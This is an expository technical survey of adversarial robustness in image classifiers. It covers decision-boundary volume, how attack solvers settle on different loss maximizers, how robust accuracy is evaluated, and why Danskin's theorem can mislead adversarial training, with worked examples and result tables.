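Curvature describes the boundary near a point. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated how much boundary a region contains, measured as its volume. The boundary in n-dimensional space has n − 1 dimensions, so its volume is a length when n = 2 and an area when n = 3.

Their method relies on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. Consider all points within a small distance w of a smooth surface with volume A. Together they fill a volume of

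$$V(w)=2w\left(A+\frac{w^2k_2}{3}+\dots\right),$$

where k₂ depends on the surface's curvature. For small w, the curvature terms are negligible and V is proportional to A. Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points in a region and counted how many lay within w of the boundary. To test a point, they used a one-step attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The attack misses some nearby boundaries, so the estimate is a lower bound apart from sampling error.

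The experiments used ten networks trained at each of several dropout rates on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose as the dropout rate increased. Results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On MNIST, the volume between classes fell with dropout under one training algorithm and rose under another.

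On MNIST, the volume V around the training images grew faster than in proportion to w, which Burfitt and colleagues attribute to curvature. This explanation is plausible because the missed boundaries should slow the growth, but the researchers did not measure curvature directly. Their hidden units were ReLUs, whose boundaries have no smooth curvature, so they treat such a boundary as an approximation to a smooth surface.

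These volumes are weak evidence of how many parts a set of maximizers has. In the two-pixel example, the flat boundary with c = 0.9 has a length of 1.41 inside the ball. The curved boundary with a = −1 and c = 1.5 has a total length of only 0.82 but encloses two separate parts.

The measured distances are also in the ℓ∞ norm. Burfitt and colleagues prove that for a random flat boundary, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances differ by a nearly constant factor, and this factor cancels when they compare networks. The ℓ1 distance to a flat boundary depends only on the slope of the steepest pixel, so two networks with equal ℓ∞ distances can have quite different ℓ1 distances.

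### How many class regions surround an image?

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) claims much greater complexity, estimating that about 10^O(100) regions of confident prediction surround an image, a number whose exponent is in the hundreds. Fort based the estimate on an experiment in which one perturbation, added to many images, moved each image to a different class chosen by the attacker. Against a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, this succeeded for every image in batches of up to about 160, after 200 optimization steps.

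The calculation from this experiment to the number of regions uses a toy model. Suppose N regions surround each image, every region has a random class, and the layouts around different images are unrelated. With C classes, a random perturbation takes all n images to their chosen classes with probability 1/Cⁿ. The model assumes that a suitable perturbation exists when N/Cⁿ is at least 1. If n_max is the largest number of images that one perturbation can attack together, then

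$$N\approx C^{\,n_{\max}}.$$

For 100 images and 1,000 classes, this gives 10³⁰⁰.

The experiment implies this number of regions only under the toy model's assumptions. Consider a two-class network that, near image i, responds only to pixel i and has one flat boundary. An attacker can choose each image's class separately by changing its pixel, so a single perturbation applied to all n images can produce any of the 2ⁿ combinations of classes. Under the toy model's assumptions, this would imply 2ⁿ regions around each image, but there are only two. The experiment shows that many combinations of classes are possible across images, not that there are many regions around any one image.

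Fort calls for a more rigorous theory and notes that n_max may be an overestimate, because the optimizer can concentrate on the easiest images in a large batch. The perturbations were also large by the usual ℓ∞ standard of 8/255, and Fort did not measure their ℓ1 norms. The number of regions within an ℓ1 budget of 12 could be far smaller.

Fort found more direct evidence in a single perturbation P. Adding P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P to an image of an aeroplane produced five different chosen classes, so the straight line through these points crosses at least five regions with wrong classes. Under the misclassification loss, neighbouring regions merge because every wrong class scores 1. Under the margin loss, each region can have its own peak, but only the highest peaks are global maximizers. The number of class regions therefore does not determine the number of separate parts of the maximizer set.

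### Do curved boundaries complicate the patterns?

Liang and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that under losses such as cross-entropy or the margin, the solution patterns "can possibly be more complicated" because deep networks have complicated nonlinear boundaries. The example with a = −1 and c = 1.5 shows that this can happen, since it splits one region of successful attacks into two. The mixed curvatures that Paiton and colleagues measured make it likely that real boundaries bend both ways.

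The idea that curvature makes the patterns more varied is less convincing as a general tendency. Under a loss without clipping, curvature can also simplify the set of maximizers. When a > 0, one dense perturbation replaces an entire edge, and even when a < 0, two maximizers replace infinitely many. Whether the patterns become more or less varied depends on the curvature along the relevant face, the loss, and the tolerance for near-maximizers.

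Small adversarial perturbations can also be varied without a curved boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) report in *The Robustness of Deep Networks* that restricting an attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space makes the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools the classifier about √(n/m) times longer. For a 100-dimensional subspace of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 5.5. They conclude that very diverse small perturbations can fool deep networks, but the same is true of a classifier with a single flat boundary.

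For ℓ1 attacks on a flat boundary, such a restriction can increase the required perturbation much less. Suppose the slopes are independent normal draws and the attacker may change only 100 randomly chosen pixel values. By a rough calculation that ignores the box constraint, the smallest successful perturbation grows by a little under 40%, because the attack needs only the steepest pixel available. An attacker whose budget moderately exceeds the minimum could therefore succeed with many different sets of pixels even if the boundary were flat.

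A direct test of the conjecture would start from successful ℓ1 attacks with nearly maximal loss, check that the changed pixels that can still move have nearly equal slopes, and measure the curvature along the face those pixels define. Comparing standard and adversarially trained networks would be especially informative, because if the flattening that Paiton and colleagues found also holds along ℓ1 faces, the maximizers of adversarially trained networks should follow the flat-boundary rule more closely than those of standard networks.

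## Which maximizers attack algorithms find

An attack returns one perturbation, even when many others would do equally well. Which one it returns depends on where the search starts, how it moves, which loss it maximizes and when it stops. Different solvers therefore produce different patterns on the same image, and Liang and colleagues argue that this variety makes robust accuracy hard to trust.

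### How a search settles on one point

In the two-pixel classifier from earlier, the true class has logit 0 and the wrong classes have logits A = −u − v − 0.8 and B = v − 0.7. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 1 ignores the box and runs projected gradient ascent on the margin loss with small steps.

At δ = 0, B is the leading wrong class, so the search brightens the second pixel until it reaches (0, 1), where the margin is 0.3, the global maximum. At (−0.5, −0.1), A leads and has the same slope in both pixels, so a search that starts there darkens both equally and ends at (−0.7, −0.3), where the margin is 0.2. No small permitted move raises the margin, so this point is a local maximizer. If the attacker draws the start uniformly from the ball, the search reaches the global maximum about 53% of the time. The remaining starts lead to different points on the edge between (−1, 0) and (0, −1),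 all with margin 0.2.

Changing the loss can change the search direction, even from the same start. At δ = 0, cross-entropy has a slope of −0.23 in the first pixel and 0.02 in the second. A search with this loss mainly darkens the first pixel and ends at (−1, 0).

The update rule matters most where pixels tie. An attack that changes only the steepest pixel at each step, and picks the first when two tie, would go from (−0.5, −0.1) to (−1, 0) instead of (−0.7, −0.3). Both endpoints have the same margin. Real ℓ1 attacks often use a rule between these two. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes both SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 attack, and the ℓ1 version of APGD as methods that change k coordinates at a time.

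Stopping early also changes the pattern. On the way from (−0.5, −0.1) to (−0.7, −0.3), the search first fools the classifier just beyond (−0.6, −0.2). The sparsity measure is 1.26 at that point and 1.31 at the end. Clipping the margin at 0.01 has almost the same effect as stopping at the first success, because the gradient is zero once the margin reaches the cap.

Attacks differ widely in how they restart and when they stop. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD, which limits the number of changed pixels, stops as soon as it succeeds. If its choice of pixels stays the same for three steps, it chooses again at random. By default, AutoAttack runs APGD and FAB from five random starts with at most 100 steps each. PWCF runs briefly from ten starts, continues from the most promising one, and stops when its estimates of stationarity and constraint violation both fall below a tolerance, usually 0.01.

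Liang and colleagues tested AutoAttack's default step limit by running APGD and FAB for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The step with the best value varied from image to image and often came after the default limit. Even these longer runs may have been too short for some images.

### Sparsity by norm, loss and solver

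To compare the patterns, Liang and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet-100 validation images under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They ran APGD and PWCF with both cross-entropy and the margin loss, and recorded the sparsity measure of each perturbation. They chose a network without adversarial training so that every perturbation would fool it. They reported the results as histograms without averages, which show the direction of each difference but not its exact size.

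Perturbations were sparsest under ℓ1, denser under ℓ2 and densest under ℓ∞, as the flat-boundary rule predicts. The same order appeared when FAB and PWCF searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.

The solver also affected how sparse the perturbations were. For the same norm and loss, PWCF's perturbations varied more in sparsity than APGD's. In the search for the smallest perturbation, they also varied more than FAB's.

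Part of the difference between PWCF and APGD may come from the loss. PWCF maximizes clipped losses, whereas Liang and colleagues describe no clipping for APGD. A clipped loss has a much larger set of maximizers, and PWCF can stop anywhere in it. Without clipping, APGD can still increase the loss by moving towards a higher peak. Running both solvers on the same clipped loss would separate the effect of the loss from that of the solver.

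Switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss changed PWCF's patterns more than APGD's. The evidence on the direction of this change comes from a single photograph of a fish. The full version discusses PWCF's ℓ2 perturbations, whose pixel changes were more concentrated near zero with the margin loss. The workshop version by Liang and colleagues shows ℓ1 perturbations of the same photograph, and these were more concentrated near zero with cross-entropy. The two observations do not contradict each other, since the norms differ, but they do not support a general rule that one loss produces sparser attacks.

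Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied the norm in small steps from p = 1 to p = 2. They attacked nine network architectures on four image datasets. For each network, dataset and norm, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its value on unmodified images. They used two measures of sparsity, one of which is a rescaled and reversed version of the ratio that Liang and colleagues used.

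Both measures had a peak near p = 1.3, although researchers usually associate sparsity with p = 1. For adversarially trained networks, this peak was the highest value in the range. Duhme and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to a change of algorithm, from APGD at p = 1 to a Frank-Wolfe method for every larger p, starting at 1.01. At each step, a Frank-Wolfe method finds the permitted perturbation that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves towards it.

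Between p = 1 and p = 1.01, where the algorithm changed, the perturbations became noticeably sparser. The norm itself can account for little of this. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is at most 8.3% larger than its ℓ1.01 norm, so the two balls nearly coincide. The separately chosen budgets may have contributed, but most of the jump probably comes from the solver. (One sentence in the paper calls APGD's perturbations the sparser ones. The counts of changed pixels and the rest of the discussion support the opposite for most models.)

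The switch does not explain the peak at p = 1.3 for adversarially trained networks, because the Frank-Wolfe method produced the results on both sides of the peak. Either the norm itself affects the results there, or the Frank-Wolfe method gets closer to the maximum for some values of p than for others.

The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues provide a more controlled test under the ℓ1 norm, because they vary only the limit on how much each pixel can change. Across 18 combinations of attack, undefended model and dataset, attacks with a limit of at most 32/255 kept a median of 97% of their original success rate, while the median effective support (the square of the sparsity measure) nearly tripled. In the most extreme case, APGD on a CIFAR-100 network, a limit of 2/255 increased the effective support more than elevenfold, and the success rate rose slightly, from 97.38% to 98.26%.

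An attacker can't always obtain these dense perturbations by trimming sparse ones. Shirian and colleagues also clipped finished perturbations to the same limits, which discards part of the change without redistributing it. Searching within the limits from the start preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attack's success than clipping did.

### Ties or missed maxima?

If two solvers return different perturbations for the same image, both perturbations may be global maximizers, or at least one solver may have failed to find one. If the losses differ, the perturbation with the lower loss is not a global maximizer, but equal losses don't show that both are, since both could be below the global maximum.

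PWCF's stopping test cannot show whether a point is a global maximizer. The test estimates whether the point is nearly stationary, a condition that local maximizers also satisfy. In the two-pixel example, (−0.7, −0.3) would pass with a margin of 0.2, although the maximum margin is 0.3.

Losses with a known maximum are an exception, because any permitted perturbation that reaches the maximum is a global maximizer. Every successful attack maximizes the misclassification loss, and in the 500-image experiment every perturbation fooled the network. So wherever APGD and PWCF returned different perturbations for an image, they found two global maximizers of that loss, unless PWCF's tolerance let its perturbation fall slightly outside the permitted set. Similarly, a permitted perturbation that reaches the cap of a clipped loss is a global maximizer of the clipped loss.

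Continuity already guarantees many such maximizers, but the experiment shows that the ones solvers return differ in sparsity. For the unclipped margin and cross-entropy losses, it doesn't show that the returned points tie for the maximum, because the maximum is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the scattered maxima that Mądry and colleagues found in ℓ∞ balls from many random starts are global. Liang and colleagues cite them as "(approximate) global maximizers", but Mądry and colleagues call them local maxima. They conjecture that other attacks using only gradients will not find much better ones. Even if that is true, the loss could be much higher elsewhere in the ball.

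Their experiment does show that where a search ends depends strongly on where it starts. Along the whole straight line between two of these maxima, the loss stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. This could not happen with a flat boundary, because every maximizer in an ℓ∞ ball would then have a positive inner product with the gradient. At least some of the scattered maxima therefore depend on how the gradient changes within the ball.

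Experiments by Shirian and colleagues give direct evidence that solvers miss global maximizers of the misclassification loss. With an ℓ1 budget of 20, APGD fooled the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16 on 63.50% of the images without a limit on the change to each pixel and on 67.25% with a limit of 4/255. Every perturbation allowed with the limit is also allowed without it, so the search without the limit must have missed an existing attack on at least 3.75% of the images. FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, reached 76.00% at the same ℓ1 budget, which raises the share that APGD missed without the pixel limit to at least 12.5%.

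Liang and colleagues found larger gaps when they measured perturbations by a perceptual distance. With the margin loss, PWCF fooled the network on every ImageNet-100 validation image while keeping any constraint violations within its tolerance. PPGD, a projected-gradient method designed for this distance, succeeded on only 38.5%. In nearly all of its failures, therefore, PPGD missed an attack that existed.

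### Does variety make robust accuracy unreliable?

Liang and colleagues conclude that measuring robust accuracy reliably requires using as many solvers as possible, to cover as many patterns as possible. They add that there may be infinitely many patterns, in which case a faithful measurement may not be achievable.

For a fixed classifier and budget, an evaluator doesn't need to find every maximizer to measure robust accuracy, which depends only on whether each image has a successful attack. If an image has one region of sparse attacks and another of dense ones, finding any point in either region shows that the image is vulnerable, and finding the rest would not change the result. Extra maximizers may even help, because they give the search more places to succeed.

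In the 500-image experiment, the solvers returned perturbations of varied sparsity, but each solver fooled the network on every image. Robust accuracy was zero with each solver alone, so combining their perturbations could not have lowered it.

An evaluation overestimates robustness when every search fails on an image that has a successful attack. Combining solvers can reduce this error. Liang and colleagues measured the effect on adversarially trained networks by counting an image as robust only if all the attacks in a group failed. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

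| Images and norm | Best single solver and loss | APGD with both losses | APGD and PWCF with both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 81.02 | 80.92 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 67.71 | 67.33 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 42.44 | 40.86 | 40.46 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 46.78 | 45.20 | 45.12 |

Under ℓ2, pooling lowered robust accuracy by 0.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.98 points on ImageNet-100, or 99 of the 5,000 validation images. Most of the ImageNet-100 drop came from running APGD with a second loss, which lowered robust accuracy from 42.44% to 40.86%. Adding PWCF's results lowered it by another 0.40 points.

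These reductions prove that each single run missed some attacks, but they do not show that variety in sparsity was responsible. A second run also adds new random starts and more computation, and the table has no comparison with running the best attack for longer. The researchers also did not report whether the perturbations were unusually sparse or dense for images where only one solver succeeded, which would test their explanation directly.

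APGD with the margin loss alone reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%, so the ℓ1 row cannot show any benefit from pooling. Since every image had a successful attack, the row does show how often the other attacks failed to find one. PWCF with the margin loss missed only 0.01% of the images, APGD with cross-entropy missed 0.97%, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, missed 2.28%. PWCF with cross-entropy missed 17.93%, about a quarter of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

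Liang and colleagues attribute PWCF's weak result to the scale of the cross-entropy gradient, which can outweigh the constraints. Some failures might instead occur because the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy does not always fool the classifier.

More recent ℓ1 results are stronger evidence for using several solvers. When Shirian and colleagues set no limit on individual pixels, no attack had the highest success rate on every undefended model.

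| Model and budget | APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, budget 4 | 96.04 | 90.80 | 95.98 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, budget 20 | 89.03 | 86.29 | 89.69 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, budget 20 | 63.50 | 71.12 | 76.00 |

On the CIFAR-10 model, an evaluator would lose little by using only APGD. But on ViT-B/16, adding FMN would raise the measured success rate by at least 12.5 points, far more than pooling did in the 2023 table.

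Zhong and Liu also cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack fooled models with dense perturbations that SLIDE had failed to find. Here the pattern and the failure do seem connected, since a search that favours sparse perturbations may miss an image whose only successful attacks are dense. This is the best argument for using a variety of solvers. They should differ in where they search, but they need not find every kind of maximizer on each image.

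Evaluations that limit the number of changed pixels give a similar result, although the permitted set is no longer an ℓ1 ball. Zhong and Liu allowed changes to 20 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image, counting a pixel's three colour channels as one. On two classifiers trained against ℓ1 attacks, their best single attack left robust accuracies of 17.9% and 18.1%. An ensemble of three attacks reduced these to 16.9% and 16.8%.

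The best member of the ensemble depended on how the classifier had been trained. A random search was strongest on all four classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, while a version of Sparse-PGD was strongest on those trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. Two versions of Sparse-PGD that differ only in how they compute one gradient left robust accuracies of 9.0% and 15.6% on one ℓ∞-trained classifier, so even a small change in the update rule can determine whether a search finds an attack.

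Weak searches have caused much larger errors. When Croce and Hein tested published defences with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was more than 30 percentage points below the reported figure in eight cases, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

### Robust accuracy or robustness radius?

Liang and colleagues recommend measuring each image's robustness radius instead of robust accuracy at one budget, partly because the radius is insensitive to multiple solutions, since all the smallest successful perturbations have the same size. But the maximum loss is also insensitive to multiple solutions. All global maximizers have the same loss and lead to the same conclusion about whether an attack exists.

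Solvers' estimates of the radius can differ even though the true radius is unique. On ImageNet-100, the mean estimated ℓ1 radius was 435.4 with FAB and 408.1 with PWCF. The difference between the two estimates for the same image had a standard deviation of 70.55.

Another test by Liang and colleagues showed errors in both kinds of search. They used PWCF to estimate radii on 60 CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 norms, then ran it again with a fixed budget. When the budget was 20% above the estimated radius, PWCF failed on 13% of the images under ℓ1.5 and 1% under ℓ8, although it had already found smaller perturbations that reached the decision boundary. When the budget was 20% below the estimate, it still succeeded on 1.67% and 6.67% of the images, so the true radius for those images was at most four fifths of the estimate.

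At any one budget, estimating the radius and running a fixed-budget attack lead to the same kind of error. Suppose an image has a true radius of 8 and a solver estimates it at 13. At a budget of 12, an evaluator using this estimate wrongly counts the image as robust, as if a fixed-budget attack had failed. A better solver corrects the mistake in either case.

The radius has other advantages unrelated to ties. It shows which images are easiest to attack and gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. It also avoids an arbitrary choice of budget, a problem that Liang and colleagues raise too. The choice matters because a classifier that is more robust than another at one budget may be less robust at a larger one.

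Scionis and colleagues found that such reversals are common. When they changed the budget from its usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. These results support reporting robust accuracy over a range of budgets, and radius estimates are a convenient way to do so.

To improve the estimates, Scionis and colleagues ran ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and kept the smallest one found for each image. They compared these ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they had not used to build the ensembles, measuring computation in forward and backward passes through the network. Under the ℓ1 norm, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 defences with 4,000 passes, and on all 13 with 12,000.

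So searching for the radius can give more reliable ℓ1 evaluations than a fixed-budget attack, if the evaluator uses enough computation and combines several solvers. Because the true radii aren't available, the comparison scores each method against the best results from a pool of attacks. It therefore can't reveal a smaller perturbation that every attack in the pool missed.

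## What several maximizers mean for adversarial training

Adversarial training updates the classifier using the perturbation it finds, and two perturbations with the same loss can lead to very different updates. The choice between them therefore matters in training, whereas an evaluator can use any successful attack on an image.

Write θ for the classifier's adjustable weights and h(θ, δ) for the loss at x + δ. The maximal loss for one image is

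$$g(\theta)=\max_{\delta}\,h(\theta,\delta),$$

where δ ranges over the permitted perturbations. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average of g over the training images as small as possible. At each step, the algorithm attacks a batch of images, holds the resulting perturbations fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and moves θ a short way against that gradient.

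This works only if the loss has a useful slope in θ. The misclassification loss has zero slope almost everywhere, and the clipped margin loss has zero slope wherever the margin exceeds the cap, so the open regions of tied attacks under these two losses give no training direction. Training normally uses cross-entropy without a cap, so only the rarer ties under unclipped losses matter here.

### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

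The maximizer changes as θ changes, so it is not obvious that an algorithm may hold δ fixed when it computes the gradient. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, deals with this problem. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a set of lecture slides, states it for a closed and bounded set of perturbations and a continuous loss whose gradient in θ exists and is continuous in both arguments. Let S(θ) be the set of maximizers. If θ moves in the direction d, the initial rate of change of g is

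$$g'(\theta;d)=\max_{\delta\in S(\theta)}\; d\cdot\nabla_\theta h(\theta,\delta).$$

Roughly, all maximizers start at the same loss, and a tiny change in θ changes the loss at each maximizer at its own rate. The loss that rises fastest (or falls slowest) becomes the new maximum. Perturbations with a clearly lower loss remain below the maximum if the change in θ is small enough.

With a single maximizer δ\*, the formula reduces to d · ∇h(θ, δ\*), so the gradient of g equals the gradient of h at δ\*. Maini and colleagues state the theorem as this equality, without mentioning uniqueness.

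Mądry and colleagues went further, arguing that the gradient at any maximizer of the inner problem gives a descent direction, meaning a direction in which a small enough step lowers g. The formal version of the corollary requires only that the gradient isn't zero.

To see the error, let v₀ be the gradient at the chosen maximizer and let d = −v₀ be the step direction. That maximizer contributes −‖v₀‖² to the formula, but g′ is the largest contribution from any maximizer, so −‖v₀‖² is only a lower bound on it. The loss falls at first order exactly when v₀ has a positive dot product with the gradient at every maximizer, and it rises if even one of those gradients makes an obtuse angle with v₀.

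The same reasoning applies when the inner problem is a minimization. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) considers the smallest loss over a set of inputs, so Danskin's formula takes a minimum instead of a maximum. The term −‖v₀‖² is then an upper bound on the directional derivative, so the gradient at any one minimizer gives a descent direction if it isn't zero.

### A tied edge that misleads training

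An ℓ1 ball with two pixels is enough to show the failure. Let the budget be 1, ignore the box constraint, and take the loss

$$h(\theta,\delta)=\theta\cdot(A\delta),\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The fixed matrix A turns the two pixel changes into two features, and θ holds the trainable weight of each feature. At θ = (1, 0), the loss is δ₁ + δ₂, so every point on the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a maximizer with loss 1. For general θ, the maximal loss is

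$$g(\theta)=\max\bigl(|\theta_1-2\theta_2|,\,|\theta_1+2\theta_2|\bigr)=|\theta_1|+2|\theta_2|.$$

The gradient of h in θ is Aδ, which differs from point to point along the edge. At the first vertex it is (1, −2), and subtracting η times this gradient moves θ to (1 − η, 2η). The step lowers the loss at the first vertex to 1 − 5η but raises the loss at the second vertex by 3η, and g = 1 + 3η for any η up to 1. For larger η, g also exceeds 1, so no step size reduces g.

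The table shows g after a step with η = 0.1 from each of five maximizers.

| Maximizer | Gradient in θ | g before | g after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 1 | 1.3 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1.3 |

A training step using the midpoint's gradient lowers g to 1 − η. Only gradients from the middle quarter of the edge, where the first pixel gets between 3/8 and 5/8 of the budget, lower g. An attack that returns a vertex and one that splits the budget evenly both reach the maximum here, but only the even split gives a useful training step.

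An even split doesn't always work. If the columns of A are (1, −1) and (1, 5), all points on the same edge still tie at θ = (1, 0), but the midpoint gives the gradient (1, 2), and a small step against it raises g to 1 + η. The maximizer (5/6, 1/6) gives the gradient (1, 0), and a small step against that gradient lowers g.

### Combining the gradients of several maximizers

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved the corollary with a counterexample in which a step against the gradient at an optimal perturbation raises the maximal loss at any learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, uses a very small counterexample in the lecture slides, where the weight θ and the perturbation δ are single numbers, δ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ. The maximal loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximizer. The gradient with respect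 to θ at δ = 1 is 1, so a descent step with learning rate η moves θ to −η and raises the maximal loss from 0 to η.

That refutes the corollary as stated, but θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step from it could have reduced the loss. The two-pixel example is worse for training because a descent direction exists and the algorithm does not find it.

As an alternative, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi, which computes many maximizers and uses them together to find a direction that lowers g. The steepest such direction has a simple form. Let v₁, …, v_k be the gradients at the maximizers. The best direction of length at most 1 is the one that makes the largest d · vᵢ as small as possible, and the minimax theorem gives

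$$\min_{\|d\|_2\le 1}\,\max_i\, d\cdot v_i\;=\;-\min_{\lambda}\Bigl\|\sum_i\lambda_i v_i\Bigr\|_2,$$

where the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. So the algorithm should find the shortest weighted average of the gradients and move against it. In the two-pixel example, the shortest average of (1, −2) and (1, 2) is (1, 0), the gradient that worked. If the shortest average is zero, as at θ = 0 in Cevher's example, no direction lowers g at first order.

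The method has to average gradients rather than perturbations. In the two-pixel example, averaging the perturbations gives the same result only because the loss is linear in δ. In a deep network, the point halfway between two maximizers may have a much lower loss. The method also depends on the search finding more than one maximizer. If every run returns the first vertex, the shortest average is (1, −2), and the original failure recurs.

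On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training with DDi was more stable than with PGD and that robustness rose faster in the early stages. The postprint of *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* limits the early gain to networks with smooth activations and without batch normalization. This setting is close to that of the theorem, which requires a loss that is smooth in θ. For networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, ordinary PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Since people usually train networks of this kind, the practical case for DDi is weak so far.

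A later experiment on text weakens it. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues, again including Cevher, trained language classifiers with DDi and attacked them by changing words. The table gives accuracy in percent on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film reviews, under two such attacks.

| Training | No attack | Textfooler | PWWS |
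|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 17.82 | 20.42 |
| PGD | 88.24 | 19.92 | 26.70 |
| DDi | 87.90 | 56.54 | 61.07 |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalization | 88.56 | 47.22 | 53.03 |
| PGD, with gradient normalization | 88.59 | 58.02 | 64.45 |
| Ordinary, with logits scaled up afterwards | 88.96 | 54.35 | 59.29 |

DDi looks about three times as robust as ordinary training under these attacks. The last row is the ordinary classifier with its logits multiplied by a large constant. This scaling changes none of its decisions, so every rewording that fools the original also fools the scaled version. The attacks fail on the scaled version only because they use its probabilities to guide their search, and it is so confident that small changes in wording hardly affect those probabilities.

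DDi had the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalization, a step that rescales the gradient before each update. Adding this step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, produced most of the apparent gain, and much of it disappeared when they corrected the confidence. So on these text classifiers, combining maximizers contributed little to the result. The CIFAR-10 gains may have a different cause, but an evaluation of DDi should rule out overconfidence.

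### Exact ties are rare, near-ties are not

One defense of the corollary is that it fails only at exact ties, which are rare. For a fixed classifier, adding a small random linear term makes the maximizer unique with probability 1. A similar result holds for θ. If h has a continuous gradient in θ, then g is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Let g be differentiable at θ, and let δ₀ be any maximizer there. The difference g(θ′) − h(θ′, δ₀) is never negative and equals zero at θ′ = θ, so its gradient is zero there. Hence ∇g(θ) = ∇h(θ, δ₀) for every maximizer δ₀.

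So for almost every θ, all maximizers have the same gradient, even if there are several, and the corollary is true. In the two-pixel example, the exceptions are the lines θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0. An algorithm that starts from random weights will almost certainly not start on either line.

It may still end up near one. Making the largest of several losses smaller tends to make them equal, in the same way that the most robust linear classifiers have many slopes of equal size. Move the example slightly off the line, to θ = (1, −s) with s small and positive. The first vertex is now the only maximizer, with loss 1 + 2s, and the second vertex has loss 1 − 2s. A step against the first vertex's gradient gives

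$$g=1-\eta+2\,|2\eta-s|\qquad(0\le\eta\le 1).$$

After a step of size η, g is lowest at η = s/2 and returns to its starting value at η = 4s/3. The corollary holds because small steps lower g, but any step larger than 4s/3 raises it. With s = 0.01, the limit is about 0.013, and a step of 0.1 raises g from 1.02 to 1.28. The largest step that doesn't raise g is a third of the difference between the two vertices' losses, which is 4s.

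A weaker version of the objection by Latorre and colleagues therefore still holds for near-ties. The loss rises only at learning rates that are large compared with the gap between competing perturbations, rather than at every learning rate. This weaker version is probably the one that matters in practice, because training uses finite steps. Combining gradients also still helps. Starting from (1, −s), a descent step using the average of the two vertices' gradients, (1, 0), lowers g for every learning rate η up to 1, even though one of the vertices isn't a maximizer.

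In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher says that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. The evidence is the same kind as the scattered maxima that Mądry and colleagues found, so it supports the view that different perturbations reach nearly equal losses, but does not establish that the losses are exactly equal.

A near-tie is harmless if the gradients at the competing perturbations roughly agree. Suppose the gradient in θ changes by at most L for each unit of ℓ1 distance between perturbations. Two perturbations in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so their gradients differ by at most 2εL. If 2εL is less than the length of v₀, all the dot products with v₀ are positive and the failure cannot occur. A smaller ε or a smoother loss makes this condition more likely to hold.

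For a two-class linear classifier and a single valid image, the failure can't occur at any budget. The gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is the perturbed image, with an extra entry of 1 for the constant term. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so all entries are non-negative and any two of these gradients have a dot product of at least 1. Averaging over images of both classes removes this guarantee, because the gradients for the other class have the opposite sign.

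### Why training makes progress anyway

Mądry and colleagues knew that their networks did not meet the theorem's assumptions, since ReLUs are not smooth and the attack finds only approximate maximizers. They relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. After explaining the false corollary, Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

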